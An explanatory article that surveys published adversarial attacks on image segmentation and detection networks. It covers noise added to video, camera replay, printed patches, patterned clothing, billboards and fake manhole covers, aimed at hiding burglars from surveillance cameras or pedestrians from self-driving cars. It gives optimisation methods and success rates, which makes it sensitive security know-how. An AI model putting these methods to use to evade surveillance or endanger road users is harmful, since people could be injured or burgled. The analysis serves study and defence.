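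These attacks still depend on knowing the model. Shen and colleagues used SAM3's weights and computed a separate pattern for each of the other models they attacked. Wang and colleagues' pattern did transfer to SAM3.1, whose mask AP fell from 45.8 to 13.7, but SAM3.1 is closely related to SAM3 and scores candidates the same way. It's less clear whether the SAM results apply to networks with a fixed list of classes. *Vanish into Thin Air* (2025), which presents a universal attack on the earlier SAM2, lists as a limitation that its method may not work on such networks.

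### Replaying old footage

A burglar would have to add this noise to the picture before the software receives it. Metzen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack requires precise control of the digital image and can't be used directly in the physical world. A burglar with that much control could send the software old footage of the empty shop instead.

*STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes this kind of substitution for a driver-assistance camera. The attack tool pauses the camera with a control command, sends prepared packets containing a false frame, and then starts the camera again. The tool must intercept the connection at least once for each new video stream to learn the port numbers in use. It might not work on a shop's cameras without changes, since they may use a different protocol or encrypt their video, though encryption that blocks false frames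 would also block noise.

The table compares these two attackers with a third, who can't touch the video at all.

| | Replays old footage | Adds noise to the live stream | Wears or places a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Video stream | Video stream | The scene |
| Knowledge of the network | None | Weights or a close substitute | Weights or a close substitute |
| Software's report, if it works | Empty shop | Empty shop | Burglar missing, the rest as usual |
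| Guard's view | Empty shop | Burglar in faint noise | Burglar with a conspicuous pattern |

Replaying footage of the empty shop requires less than the noise attack and achieves more. Both require access to the stream and an image of the empty shop, which the noise attacker uses to make his target, but he also needs the segmentation network. The noise fools only the software, so any guard who looks at the screen sees a burglary in progress, and the recording will show it too.

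*Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) reports a test in which one fixed pattern, added to a phone's live video, made an image classifier label a coffee mug as a ping-pong ball throughout a clip. Compression is a greater obstacle than adding the pattern, because cameras usually compress their video before sending it, and compression discards fine detail. In *Fashion-Guided Adversarial Attack on Person Segmentation* (2021), Treu, Le and colleagues computed ordinary PGD noise for individual images and reduced a person-segmentation network's score to 3.7 out of 100. Saving the images as JPEG files at quality 80 raised the score to 56.1, close to the 57.9 they measured with random noise. Universal patterns may survive compression better, especially those that also change low frequencies, and the noise that Shen and colleagues computed withstood blurring. But an attacker can't assume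 that a pattern that works on uncompressed images will work on a camera's stream.

An attacker could get around compression by adding the noise after the software has decompressed the video, for instance with malware on the computer that analyses it. That malware could also feed old frames to the network while the guard still sees the live picture. It might even be able to switch off the alarm, which would make the noise unnecessary.

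Adding noise is more useful to an attacker than replaying old footage when somebody would notice what the old footage leaves out. A guard may expect to see a colleague on his rounds, a delivery van outside the window or the correct time on a wall clock, and with noise he still sees all of them. The attacker then relies on the guard not looking closely unless the software raises an alarm, which is plausible if one person is responsible for dozens of cameras.

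The attacker may also need the software's reports to remain believable. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) assumes an attacker who wants the system to miss malicious actions and recognise all others. A static target doesn't achieve this, because it removes other people along with the burglar. It would also make the software report an empty room in a shop full of customers, and a check that compares successive frames might detect that the map never changes. A static target is most convincing in a closed shop at night, where replay also works best. The case for using noise instead of replay is stronger with a dynamic target, where the attacker removes one class and the rest of the map follows the live scene.

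### Evading the camera without access to the video

Most burglars can't alter a video stream. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) consider it more realistic to assume that an attacker controls only a system's surroundings, although most research is about attackers who can edit pixels.

A sticker on the lens is the closest physical equivalent to universal noise, since it adds the same pattern to every image. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes a sticker with a computed pattern of dots that made a classifier mistake a keyboard for a computer mouse from most angles and distances. The attacker has to reach the camera but, unlike a replay attacker, doesn't need its data, so this may be the best use for a universal pattern against a fixed camera. However, the optics limit which patterns the camera can register, while Metzen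 and colleagues could set every colour value separately. The dots also had to change only one label per image, not a whole label map.

A burglar who can't reach the camera may still be able to attack its software by carrying a printed pattern. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a square of printed cardboard, about 40 centimetres wide, that a person holds in front of the body to attack the object detector YOLOv2. The software in Axis's cameras also appears to perform object detection.

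Thys and colleagues computed the patch from photographs of many different people. At each step they pasted it onto everyone the detector had found, randomly varying its size, brightness and contrast and rotating it by up to 20 degrees. They adjusted it to lower the detector's highest "objectness" score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain any object. The loss function they minimised also favoured printable colours and smooth transitions between them. Lowering the score for the class "person" was less effective. When they tried to lower both scores at once, one of the resulting patches looked like a teddy bear, and the detector identified it as one.

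On test photographs with the best patch pasted in, the detector found 26.5% of the people it had found without a patch. With a patch of random noise, it found 87.1%, so covering part of the body explains only a small part of the effect. There is no such figure for the printed patch, but Thys and colleagues filmed it and reported that it seemed to work quite well as long as the person held it in the right position.

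A patch that hides about three out of four people in separate photographs would not necessarily hide one burglar for a whole minute. If the detector had an independent 26.5% chance of finding him in each frame, he would get through ten frames undetected only about 5% of the time. Successive frames are similar, so his real odds are probably better than that while he stands still and faces the camera, and worse when he turns or needs his hands. Software that waits for several detections in a row before raising an alarm would help him. The patch also transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different architecture. *OmniPatch* (2026) aims to create patches that transfer between transformer and convolutional models for semantic segmentation.

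A patterned garment would leave the burglar's hands free and attract less attention than a sheet of cardboard. Treu and colleagues developed a similar method, FashionAdv, though their aim was to protect people's privacy in photographs they share online. It finds the clothes in an image and blends in a texture from a fashion photograph, altered so that YOLACT, an instance segmentation network, no longer segments the wearer. On 1,000 images, YOLACT's score fell to 18.4, compared with 58.4 for random noise.

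Unlike the PGD noise, these textures survived compression, with a score of 19.9 at JPEG quality 80 and 20.8 at quality 10. Treu and colleagues achieved this by randomly blurring, distorting, recolouring and compressing the image while they computed the texture. When they computed a texture without these changes, even mild blurring raised the score to 50.5.

However, these clothes exist only in image files, and the team computed a new texture for each photograph, in 200 steps. A burglar wears the same jacket in every frame, so he would need a single texture that works in every pose, at every distance and under the shop's lighting. FashionAdv does not provide one. The 2026 attacks on SAM3 by Shen and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues also added noise only to digital images.

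## Hiding pedestrians while leaving the rest of the label map intact

A static target, which makes the network output the same label map for every image, suits a fixed camera. In a moving car, the network would soon label a wall as road. The car might crash, but the attacker would have little control over how. To make the car drive normally but fail to detect pedestrians, the attacker needs a target that follows the live scene and leaves out only the pedestrians. Metzen and colleagues called this a dynamic target and named emergency braking as a system it could be used to attack.

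Fischer and colleagues had already used such targets for single photographs. With universal noise, the same pattern has to produce a different target in every image.

### Building the target

The attacker runs the network on each training image and keeps its label map, ŷ. The target y then follows two rules:

yᵢ = ŷᵢ, if ŷᵢ is not "person"

yᵢ = ŷⱼ, if ŷᵢ is "person"

Here j is the pixel closest to i that the network labelled as something other than a person. If a person pixel lies three columns from a road pixel and five from a parked car, its target label is road. A standing person is narrow, so the nearest non-person pixel is usually to one side, and the filled map looks much like the street behind the person. In the middle of a crowd, the label may come from far away and match the background less well.

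The attacker needs these targets only for the images on which he computes the noise. With universal noise, a dynamic target is harder to reach than a static one. Noise for a static target can contain a faint picture of the one scene the attacker wants, but he has to finish the noise for a dynamic target before he knows where the pedestrians will be. That noise has to remove people from the label map wherever they appear, without changing the label of a wall or a bus that is in the same place in another image.

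### Weighting the two aims

The attacker wants to hide the people and keep everything else. If he averages the loss over all pixels, the second aim dominates because it involves far more of them. Metzen and colleagues therefore split the loss into two sums with different weights:

J_ω = (1/N) × { ω × Σ_person (−log pᵢ) + (1 − ω) × Σ_other (−log pᵢ) }

The first sum covers the pixels that the network labelled "person" in the clean image, and the second covers all others. As before, pᵢ is the probability of the target label. Only the removal of people counts at ω = 1, only the background counts at ω = 0, and all pixels count equally at ω = 0.5.

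A photograph of 1,024 by 512 pixels has 524,288 pixels, and the only pedestrian in it might cover 2,000 of them. If a change to the noise lowers the loss by 1 at each person pixel and raises it by 0.1 at each of the other 522,288, the decreases add up to 2,000 and the increases to about 52,000. Without weights, the change therefore raises the total loss. With ω = 0.9999, the decreases still add up to about 2,000 but the increases to only about 5, so the change lowers the total loss.

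Metzen and colleagues tried several weights at ε = 10. On the Cityscapes validation photographs, which they had not used to compute the noise, they measured what share of the pixels the network had originally labeled as person received any other label, and what share of all other pixels kept their original label.

| ω | Person pixels hidden | Background pixels preserved |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | 41% | 96% |
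| 0.9 | 70% | 94% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 91% |
| 0.999 | 88% | 89% |
| 0.9999 | 92% | 86% |

The last value, ω = 0.9999, gives the person pixels much more weight than is needed to make up for their small number. The example has about 261 other pixels for each person pixel, so ω = 0.996 would give the two groups equal total weight. At 0.9999, the person pixels together have about 38 times the weight of the entire background. Metzen and colleagues needed this value to hide 92% of the person pixels, but the attack has no threshold below which it fails. An attacker content with hiding 88% could choose 0.999 and damage less of the background.

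Newer attacks still use such weights. EroSeg, the method in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026), weights foreground pixels by λ and background pixels by 1 − λ.

### Why the noise repeats

The second difficulty is overfitting. A noise pattern the size of the photograph has about 1.6 million adjustable colour values, while only 1,700 of the Cityscapes training photographs contain pedestrians. The pattern can easily become fitted to the exact places where people stood in those photographs. At ε = 10, Metzen and colleagues hid nearly 100% of the person pixels in their training images however many images they used, so success on training images is little evidence that the pattern will work on new ones.

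They therefore computed a square tile of 512 by 512 pixels and repeated it, filling the photograph with two copies side by side. This halves the number of adjustable values and lets a pedestrian on the left of a training image help shape the noise on the right. Smaller tiles hid more people in new images but preserved less of the background. Using more training images also improved the hiding.

Most of the damage to the background comes from using one noise pattern for every image, because noise computed for each image separately hid the pedestrians and left the rest of the label map intact almost perfectly. Overfitting does not explain the damage, which was about as large on the training images as on new ones. Metzen and colleagues suspected that their optimisation was the cause and that a better attack could reduce the damage.

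On new images, the noise hid 34% of the person pixels with a noise limit of ε = 2, 81% at ε = 5 and 92% at ε = 10. Doubling the limit to ε = 20 raised this only to 93%, with 87% of the background preserved.

When Metzen and colleagues added the Cityscapes noise to CamVid images without adapting it, 84.5% of the person pixels disappeared from the label map and 79.6% of the background pixels kept their labels. The attack therefore carries over to another camera, though it also changes about a fifth of the background labels. They did not test this noise on a second network. Their static pattern failed to produce its target on PSPNet, so there is little reason to expect the dynamic one to hide pedestrians from a network whose weights the attacker lacks.

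### One pedestrian, counted in pixels

A rate of 92% means that 1,840 of the 2,000 pixels showing the pedestrian in the example lose their label. He covers about 0.4% of the photograph, so hiding him completely would lower the network's pixel accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points.

The attack falls well short of its aim of leaving the rest of the label map intact. It preserves 86% of the background but alters the other 14%, or about 73,000 pixels, which is more than 36 times the area of the pedestrian. Metzen and colleagues conceded that the map looks uneven and that a person who inspected it closely would probably become suspicious.

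How much these pixels matter depends on where they are. *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) proposes a test that accounts for this. The test ignores errors outside a critical region of the picture, and errors along an object's outline where the network has merely confused the two sides. It then moves a square window across the rest of the map and rates the map unsafe if the share of wrong pixels in any window is too high. The smallest window corresponds to the smallest object that matters at a chosen distance. Under this test, a few hundred wrong pixels clustered in the car's lane may matter more than thousands in the sky.

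Cheng and colleagues also give an example in which the height of the picture covers 10 metres at a distance of 50 metres. On a map 512 pixels high, each pixel then corresponds to about 2 centimetres, and a pedestrian of 2,000 pixels is roughly the size of an adult. At this scale, the 160 remaining person pixels would together cover a patch about 25 centimetres square, slightly more than a head.

A braking function that reacts to small regions might still stop the car if those pixels are in one piece. It would probably discard specks scattered over the body, because software that braked for every speck would also brake for ordinary labelling errors. The 92% is an average, so the noise might also hide eleven pedestrians completely and leave a twelfth untouched. Metzen and colleagues don't report which of these cases is typical, and their experiment didn't include a braking function. A car that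 tracks objects from frame to frame could also recover a pedestrian who disappears only occasionally.

A person pixel counts as hidden in the published rate if it receives any other label, including car, rider or pole. A function that brakes for every obstacle in the lane would still stop for those. To get past such a function, the attacker has to get the pedestrian labeled as something the car may drive over, and the rate does not show how often this happens.

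### Inconspicuous input and inconspicuous output

Metzen and colleagues call an attack inconspicuous if it does not arouse the suspicion of people monitoring the system, at least at a cursory look. The attacker may therefore change the input only slightly, which is why ε is small, and the output has to look roughly as a person would expect for that scene, which is why the attack preserves the background.

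In an ordinary car, however, nobody monitors the label map. The driver watches the road while one program passes the map to another many times a second. If the only purpose of keeping the background labels intact were to deceive a human observer, the attacker could ignore the background and set ω to 1.

The attacker still has a reason to keep the background intact, because the rest of the car's software may depend on it. If some of the 73,000 altered pixels turned the lane into sidewalk, the car might slow down or hand control back to the driver, and either could save the pedestrian. Software can also check the map for sudden changes or patchy regions. To keep the car driving as usual, the attacker therefore needs a map that the software accepts, which isn't the same as one that looks right to a person. Scattered specks in the sky would look odd without affecting how the car drives, but a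 uniform error in the shape of the road might look natural and steer the car off it.

An attacker who alters the camera's digital images inside the car has even less reason to keep the noise faint, since the driver doesn't see those images either. He could use a much larger ε or paint the pedestrian out of the picture. But painting requires him to find the pedestrian in every frame, while he can add universal noise without knowing where the pedestrian is. Faint noise would also be harder to detect afterwards if investigators examined recorded video.

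Faint noise helps an attacker avoid being noticed by a guard who watches the video. Leaving the rest of the label map intact matters to a human observer only if they see the map itself, as an engineer in a test vehicle might.

### Removing, adding and moving people

In *Semantically Stealthy Adversarial Attacks against Segmentation Models*, Chen, Wang and Crandall (2021) widened the choice of targets by removing people from the label map, adding people who were not there, or doing both at once so that a person seemed to stand somewhere else. They call these attacks stealthy because the altered map still looks plausible, though this again matters only if someone looks at the map.

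Chen and colleagues trained a second network, the generator, to produce different noise for each photograph in a single pass, so the attacker does not have to optimise the noise image by image. This removes much of the computing time that makes image-specific attacks impractical on live video, but the attacker still has to change every frame before the car's network receives it. Chen and colleagues also trained part of the generator to segment the photograph, on the theory that finding objects and attacking them require similar information. Without this extra task, the share of people removed on Cityscapes fell from 74.7% to 62.9%.

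One method removes a person or rider by giving each affected pixel the network's second most likely label instead of the nearest other label. This is quicker than searching for neighbours, but it can leave an obstacle behind. In one example, the people's pixels were relabelled as a mixture of building, car, sidewalk and road.

The table shows their results against an FCN-8s at ε = 10, on Cityscapes and two other street-photo datasets. The first figure in each cell is the share of targeted pixels that received the intended label, and the second is the share of other pixels that kept their labels.

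| Dataset | Remove people | Add people | Move people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 74.7% / 91.4% | 91.3% / 92.8% | 67.7% / 88.7% |
| BDD100K | 66.6% / 97.1% | 68.7% / 92.5% | 66.5% / 90.6% |
| Mapillary | 68.4% / 96.4% | 78.7% / 88.6% | 56.1% / 85.4% |

Adding people succeeded more often than removing them on all three datasets, though the difference on BDD100K was only two points. Chen and colleagues suggest that the surroundings matter less when the attacker adds a person. On BDD100K and Mapillary, however, adding people disturbed more of the remaining map than removing them did. Moving people, which combines both tasks, was the hardest.

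The generator behind these figures was 4% of the size of the network under attack. A generator about twice the size of that network removed over 96% of the people on each dataset. The team gives no background figure for that test, so it is unclear whether the larger generator also changed less of the background.

They also trained generators against one version of DeepLabV3+ and used them on another with a different encoder. The success rates were between 83% and 97%, much higher than the failure of Metzen's static pattern on PSPNet would suggest. But the two versions share most of their design, and each rate combines people and background, so if all pixels count equally, it mostly reflects the background.

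*Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference between adding and removing objects with another kind of attack. The attacker tampers with some of the training images and labels so that the trained network behaves normally until a chosen mark appears in the scene. On BDD100K, turning road into cars had success rates of 96% to 98% across three networks, compared with 91% to 94% for turning cars into road. Both tests involve the same two classes, which makes the comparison fairly direct.

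People were harder to erase than cars. Zhang and colleagues succeeded in relabelling people as road about 75% of the time, and riders only 41% of the time. Erasing a car worked best with the mark at its centre, where the success rate was 94%, and the rate fell to 70% when the mark was outside the car. These numbers apply to an attacker who can corrupt the training data, so they are at most indirect evidence about attacks that use noise against an ordinary network.

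### Obstacles that do not exist

A car that brakes hard for an imaginary pedestrian can be hit from behind. Reports of needless braking show that this danger exists even without an attacker. *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), a notice from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a review of 347 reports that may relate to false emergency braking in Daimler trucks. Of these reports, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a fatality. Daimler said that the vast majority of such events are very short and slow the truck by five miles per hour.

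In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles because software in their front cameras could apply the brakes unexpectedly, increasing the risk of a crash (NHTSA, *Forward Collision Avoidance System May Activate Brakes Unexpectedly*, 2026). Hyundai had received 376 reports, including four of rear-end crashes, with four alleged injuries in all (Fox Business, *Hyundai recalls over 421,000 vehicles to fix software bug causing unexpected braking*, 2026).

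Most needless braking does no damage. Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of needless braking in nearly 695,000 Teslas after finding a low demonstrated safety risk. The braking generally did not create a significant risk of a rear-end collision. Braking for an obstacle that isn't there causes harm mainly when another vehicle follows too closely or the car stops somewhere dangerous, whereas failing to brake for a pedestrian in the car's lane may kill them. Developers therefore prioritize reducing the number of missed pedestrians, which *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) describes as the primary safety objective in training a pedestrian detector. A detector tuned this way probably also reacts more readily to a false pedestrian.

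Inventing an obstacle requires much less control over the label map than hiding a pedestrian. To hide a pedestrian, the attacker has to relabel nearly all of the pedestrian's pixels as something the car may drive over, and leave the surrounding lane clear. An invented obstacle only requires one sufficiently large region in the lane, labeled as almost anything the car has to avoid, and errors in the rest of the map matter little.

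Partial success also helps an attacker who adds a false person more than one who hides a real person. Chen and colleagues' rates on BDD100K were nearly the same for adding and removing people. For a pedestrian of 2,000 pixels, those rates would produce a false person of about 1,370 pixels, which is still a large region in the lane. Hiding a real person of the same size would leave about 670 pixels, which might well be enough for the car to brake.

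Even ordinary scenes can set off the brakes. *NHTSA*, an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, mentions false alarms caused by the shadow of an overpass and by guardrails on a curve. An untargeted attack may therefore be enough to cause needless braking, as Shekhar and colleagues warned. An attack meant to hide a pedestrian could also trigger the brakes by accident. If enough of the 73,000 disturbed background pixels formed an apparent obstacle in the lane, the car might brake in time to avoid hitting the pedestrian.

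## Attacks with printed objects on the road

An attack with a roadside poster requires no access to the passing cars, whereas the noise attacks described so far require editing the camera's images before the network receives them. *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models* (Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues, 2022) considers only objects in the scene, because anyone who controls a car's image data has more effective ways to attack the car. Printed patterns can disturb semantic segmentation, but the effect shrinks as the tests become more realistic. Two patterns pasted into street photographs ruined most of the label map, while a real poster disturbed only the area around it.

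### Computing a patch that survives printing

An attacker can change the pixels inside an adversarial patch by any amount, but cannot change those outside it. Like universal noise, the patch has to work on many images.

A printed patch never reaches the network exactly as the attacker designed it. The car approaches it from different angles, in sun or shade, and the camera adds noise of its own. Athalye and colleagues introduced a method for this problem called expectation over transformation, or EOT. Before each step of the computation, the program changes the patch's size, position and lighting at random, and the attacker looks for the patch that does the most damage on average:

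δ* = argmax_δ E [ J( g(x, t(δ), η), y ) ]

Here δ is the patch, x is a street photograph and y is its correct label map. The function t randomly changes the patch's appearance, η is a random position and size, and g pastes the patch into the photograph. J is the loss from the earlier attacks, and E is the average over all photographs and random changes. In practice the attacker adds up the gradients from many random versions, updates the patch with the sum and clips the result to valid colours. A detail that fools the network only when the patch is exactly 300 pixels tall helps in few of these versions, so the gradients from the others outweigh it.

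Two more terms in the loss prepare the patch for printing. A smoothness term penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels, because abrupt colour changes are usually lost in printing and photography. A printability term penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. Thys and colleagues used similar terms for their cardboard patch against person detectors.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues also changed the main loss, because they had found that pixels already labelled wrongly outweighed those still to be changed. SegPGD addresses the same problem. Their version ignores the pixels of the patch and divides the rest into correctly and wrongly labelled ones. It scales the two groups' gradients to the same length, then weights the gradient of the correct group by γ, the share of pixels still labelled correctly,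 and that of the wrong group by 1 − γ. At the start, when the network labels perhaps 90% of the pixels correctly, the correct group therefore gets a weight of 0.9. Against ICNet, the computation settled after about 25 passes through the images. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network's score was still falling slowly after 200 passes, which took nearly six hours.

An attacker who targets a particular billboard can use the scene-specific variant instead of random positions. For each training image, he uses the camera's position and lens data to calculate how the billboard looks from there, then warps the patch to fit. This requires a digital model of the street. Nesti and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA, which supplies all the measurements. CARLA can also import real street maps, but somebody still has to model the billboards and other objects by hand.

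### Patches pasted into photographs

Rossolini and colleagues computed patches on 250 Cityscapes training photographs and tested them on all 500 validation photographs. They attacked ICNet, BiSeNet and DDRNet, three networks fast enough for video. They compared one patch near the centre of the photograph with two smaller patches, one in the left half and one in the right, with about the same total area. The table shows mIoU outside the patches, first with random patterns and then with computed ones.

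| Network | Patches | 2% of the image | 4% of the image | 9% of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | One | 0.76 → 0.62 | 0.75 → 0.55 | 0.75 → 0.43 |
| ICNet | Two | 0.74 → 0.49 | 0.72 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.21 |
| BiSeNet | One | 0.67 → 0.48 | 0.67 → 0.32 | 0.65 → 0.22 |
| BiSeNet | Two | 0.64 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.45 | 0.60 → 0.20 |
| DDRNet | One | 0.77 → 0.70 | 0.77 → 0.63 | 0.76 → 0.53 |
| DDRNet | Two | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.73 → 0.55 | 0.72 → 0.35 |

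At 9%, two patches reduced ICNet's mIoU to 0.21, low enough to make the segmentation map nearly useless for driving. Two patches usually did more damage than one of the same total area. BiSeNet was the exception at the smaller sizes, which suggests that each patch must be large enough to have an effect on its own.

PSPNet, which is slower and combines information from the whole image, did far worse. In Nesti and colleagues' tests, a patch covering 9% of the image reduced its mIoU to 0.01, compared with 0.67 for a random patch. This fits Nakka and Salzmann's finding that networks that rely on distant context are easier to attack by changing parts of the image far from the target.

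However, 9% is a large share of the image. The area an object fills in a photograph falls with the square of its distance, so a poster that fills 9% at 10 metres fills only about 2% at 20 metres and 0.6% at 40. A patch pasted into the image can also appear in front of the road or the car ahead, where nobody could put up a poster.

Nesti and colleagues also computed patches without EOT, placing them in the exact centre of the photograph with no random changes. These were stronger on photographs. At the largest size, the patch without EOT cut DDRNet's score to 0.09, while the one with EOT cut it only to 0.45. Such figures make a patch look dangerous, but they were obtained without any of the difficulties a printed patch would meet.

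### Billboards in a simulator

In CARLA, the team placed billboards measuring 3.75 by 7.5 metres at three roadside locations. They retrained the networks on images from the simulator, computed each patch on 150 views of the scene, and tested it on 100 others. For the test, they attached the patch to the billboard so that the simulator rendered it with the correct perspective.

The patches without EOT had almost no effect here. Their scores were within two points of those for random patterns in every scene, even though the same method had nearly destroyed DDRNet's output on photographs.

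The other patches were only slightly more effective. Across the nine combinations of network and scene, a single billboard with an EOT patch lowered mIoU by about five points on average, and one with a scene-specific patch by about six. The largest drop was 13 points, for BiSeNet in the first scene (from 0.44 to 0.31) and DDRNet in the second (from 0.62 to 0.49). In several other cases, a 28-square-metre billboard lowered mIoU by only two or three points.

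Rossolini and colleagues then added a second billboard of the same size to each scene and reported that the attack improved considerably. Their figures support this only for some combinations. BiSeNet's score fell from 0.39 to 0.23 in the first scene, but over all nine combinations the average drop with scene-specific patches rose only from about six points to about seven. With EOT patches, the average drop was about one point. Knowing the exact geometry therefore matters more when the attack uses two patches.

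### A printed poster

Both papers describe the printed test. The team mounted an action camera on a car's dashboard and collected 1,000 images while driving through their city. They used these images to compute an EOT patch against ICNet, printed it as a 1 by 2 metre poster, and filmed the poster from the approaching car.

The poster changed the labels in a sizeable area around it, but not in distant parts of the picture. A printed random pattern did not have this effect. The disturbance grew as the car came closer. Of the frames the team published, their patch detector flagged only the nearest.

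The video had no hand-made labels, so Rossolini and colleagues compared ICNet's label map for each frame with the one it produced after they painted the poster white in that frame. In the earlier frames, fewer than 15% of the pixels outside the poster had different labels. This measure does not show whether the changed pixels were in the car's lane or on a wall behind the poster.

Nesti and colleagues questioned the practical relevance of such attacks because the effect was limited. Their result makes the 2017 scenarios less plausible for posters, especially since the attackers in this test knew the network's weights and had photographs from the same city. But the team tested only one poster against one network, did not try the scene-specific method outdoors, and used a poster with less than a tenth of the area of the simulated billboards. Further tests were difficult because they needed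 a quiet street where the network performed well, a large, rigid, high-resolution print, and steady weather.

### Road into sidewalk, but pedestrians stay

All these attacks were untargeted. In the pedestrian scenario, a poster would have to remove people from the label map without changing the rest. Rossolini and colleagues tested this on Cityscapes photographs, again with patches covering about 9% of the image. They used two patches because targeted attacks with one proved very difficult.

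The table shows the IoU of the class under attack before and after the team computed the patches. The patches were meant to give people and sidewalks the labels of their nearest neighbours. "Single photo" means that the team computed the patches for one photograph and averaged the results of 100 such attacks. "Universal" means that the same patches had to work on all validation photographs.

| Intended change | Patches | ICNet | BiSeNet | DDRNet |
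|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road to sidewalk | Single photo | 0.96 → 0.81 | 0.96 → 0.07 | 0.97 → 0.00 |
| Road to sidewalk | Universal | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.37 | 0.98 → 0.12 |
| Sidewalk to neighbours | Single photo | 0.77 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.47 | 0.84 → 0.08 |
| Sidewalk to neighbours | Universal | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.85 → 0.83 | 0.90 → 0.52 |
| Pedestrians to neighbours | Single photo | 0.48 → 0.19 | 0.56 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.26 |
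| Pedestrians to neighbours | Universal | 0.76 → 0.73 | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

The universal patches lowered DDRNet's IoU for pedestrians by only 0.01. BiSeNet's fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.70. If its other errors stayed the same, it lost about 18% of the pedestrian pixels it had labelled correctly, whereas Metzen and colleagues' noise, which covered the whole image, hid 92% of pedestrian pixels. Patches made for single photographs worked better, but an attacker can't print a new patch for every camera frame.

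Making the model label road as sidewalk was much easier than hiding pedestrians, at least on DDRNet. Road fills the lower part of almost every photograph, so the same pattern can attack it each time, whereas people vary in position and appearance. A car that suddenly detects sidewalk ahead might brake, so a poster seems better suited to causing needless braking than to hiding a pedestrian. However, the road attack worked poorly against ICNet, and Rossolini and colleagues tested it only with patches pasted into photographs.

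### Why distant pixels are hard to control

In a convolutional network, the label of a pixel depends on a window of the image around it. A patch outside that window can't affect the label, and a patch near the window's edge has to outweigh the evidence closer to the pixel. Rossolini and colleagues point out that fast networks usually have fewer modules that gather context from far away, which reduces the distance at which a patch can affect labels.

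SegFormer uses attention, so a patch can affect its predictions in distant parts of the image. When Shekhar and colleagues pasted a patch into the centre of a photograph, SegFormer labelled sky and vegetation at the top and left as "building", while the convolutional networks mostly made mistakes near the patch. With newer architectures, a poster could therefore cause errors farther from where it appears in the image.

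In *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation*, Kontár and Horváth (2022) tried to calculate a limit on how precisely a small patch can control a large area. The networks they studied divide all possible inputs into regions, and within each region every output score is a linear function of the input. They estimated the largest number of regions that a patch can reach and compared it with the number of possible label maps. By their count, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels could produce every possible label map for an area of at most 194 by 194 pixels on one version of DeepLabV3 and at most 118 by 118 pixels on an FCN.

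One step of their proof is doubtful. They assume that a pixel's label can change only when the input crosses into another region, but the scores are linear within a region, and the highest-scoring class can change there too. If the score for road is 1 + x and the score for person is 2 − x, the label changes from person to road as x rises past 0.5, even though the input stays in the same region.

A simpler count supports this conclusion. A patch of 20 by 20 pixels has 1,200 colour values, each with 256 possible settings, so there are 256^1,200 different patches, or about 10^2,890. With 19 classes, an area of n pixels has 19^n possible label maps. There are more maps than patches once n exceeds about 2,260, roughly a square of 47 by 47 pixels. For a given photograph and position, patches of this size therefore cannot produce every possible label map of an area six or more times their own. A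 printed patch has fewer distinguishable colours, so its limit is lower.

But an attacker needs only one map that leaves out a pedestrian, and neither count shows that such a map is impossible to produce, as Kontár and Horváth acknowledge about their own count. In one of their examples, a patch computed for a single photograph removed a pedestrian completely. In another, a 2-by-2-pixel patch on the headlight of a parked car changed the labels of 7,461 pixels. Patches can change the labels of a large area much more easily than they can determine what the new labels will be.

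### Patches on the object itself

An attacker can avoid the problem of distance by putting the pattern on the object he wants the network to mislabel. To test this with a printed patch, Kontár and Horváth trained a small network on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, and computed a patch under varying distances, angles and lighting. When they attached the print to a real blue cylinder, the network labelled it as a cube. They present this as a demonstration that needs more thorough study, and their network, with only three kinds of object, is much simpler than a car's.

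This approach has already worked against object detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a test in which a car drove towards a pedestrian who wore a pattern on an A4 sheet on his chest. The detector found him with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but failed to find him when it showed the pattern. This result doesn't carry over directly to segmentation, because a detector reports a single box for the person, while a segmentation network labels his head, arms and legs separately. The attacker would also have to trick the victim into wearing the patch, perhaps by selling him a patterned jacket.

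An attacker can place a patch on the road surface without such cooperation. *Adversarial Manhole* (Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues, 2024) disguises the patch as a manhole cover, which drivers are used to seeing in many designs. The patch is meant to make the segmentation network report an obstacle, such as a wall, a person or a vehicle, where there is only road. It also attacks a second network that estimates distances from the camera image.

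Suryanto and colleagues generated 2,656 images in CARLA and used the depth of each pixel to lay the patch flat on the road. One term in their loss function lowers the predicted probability of road within the patch, another raises the probability of the obstacle classes, and a third keeps the pattern similar to pictures of real manhole covers.

On test images, DDRNet labelled 96% of the road pixels under the patch as obstacles, compared with none for ordinary covers and random patterns. A patch made with Nesti and colleagues' method changed the labels of 40% of these pixels to something other than road, but only 4% to one of the intended obstacles. The attack depended on depth-based placement of the patch, and when Suryanto and colleagues used random changes of perspective instead, the success rate fell from about 97% to 1%.

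The effect hardly spread beyond the cover. The wrongly labelled area was about as large as the patch on DDRNet and around three times as large on ICNet. That may be enough for this attack, since a false obstacle in the lane only needs to be as big as the smallest object the car brakes for.

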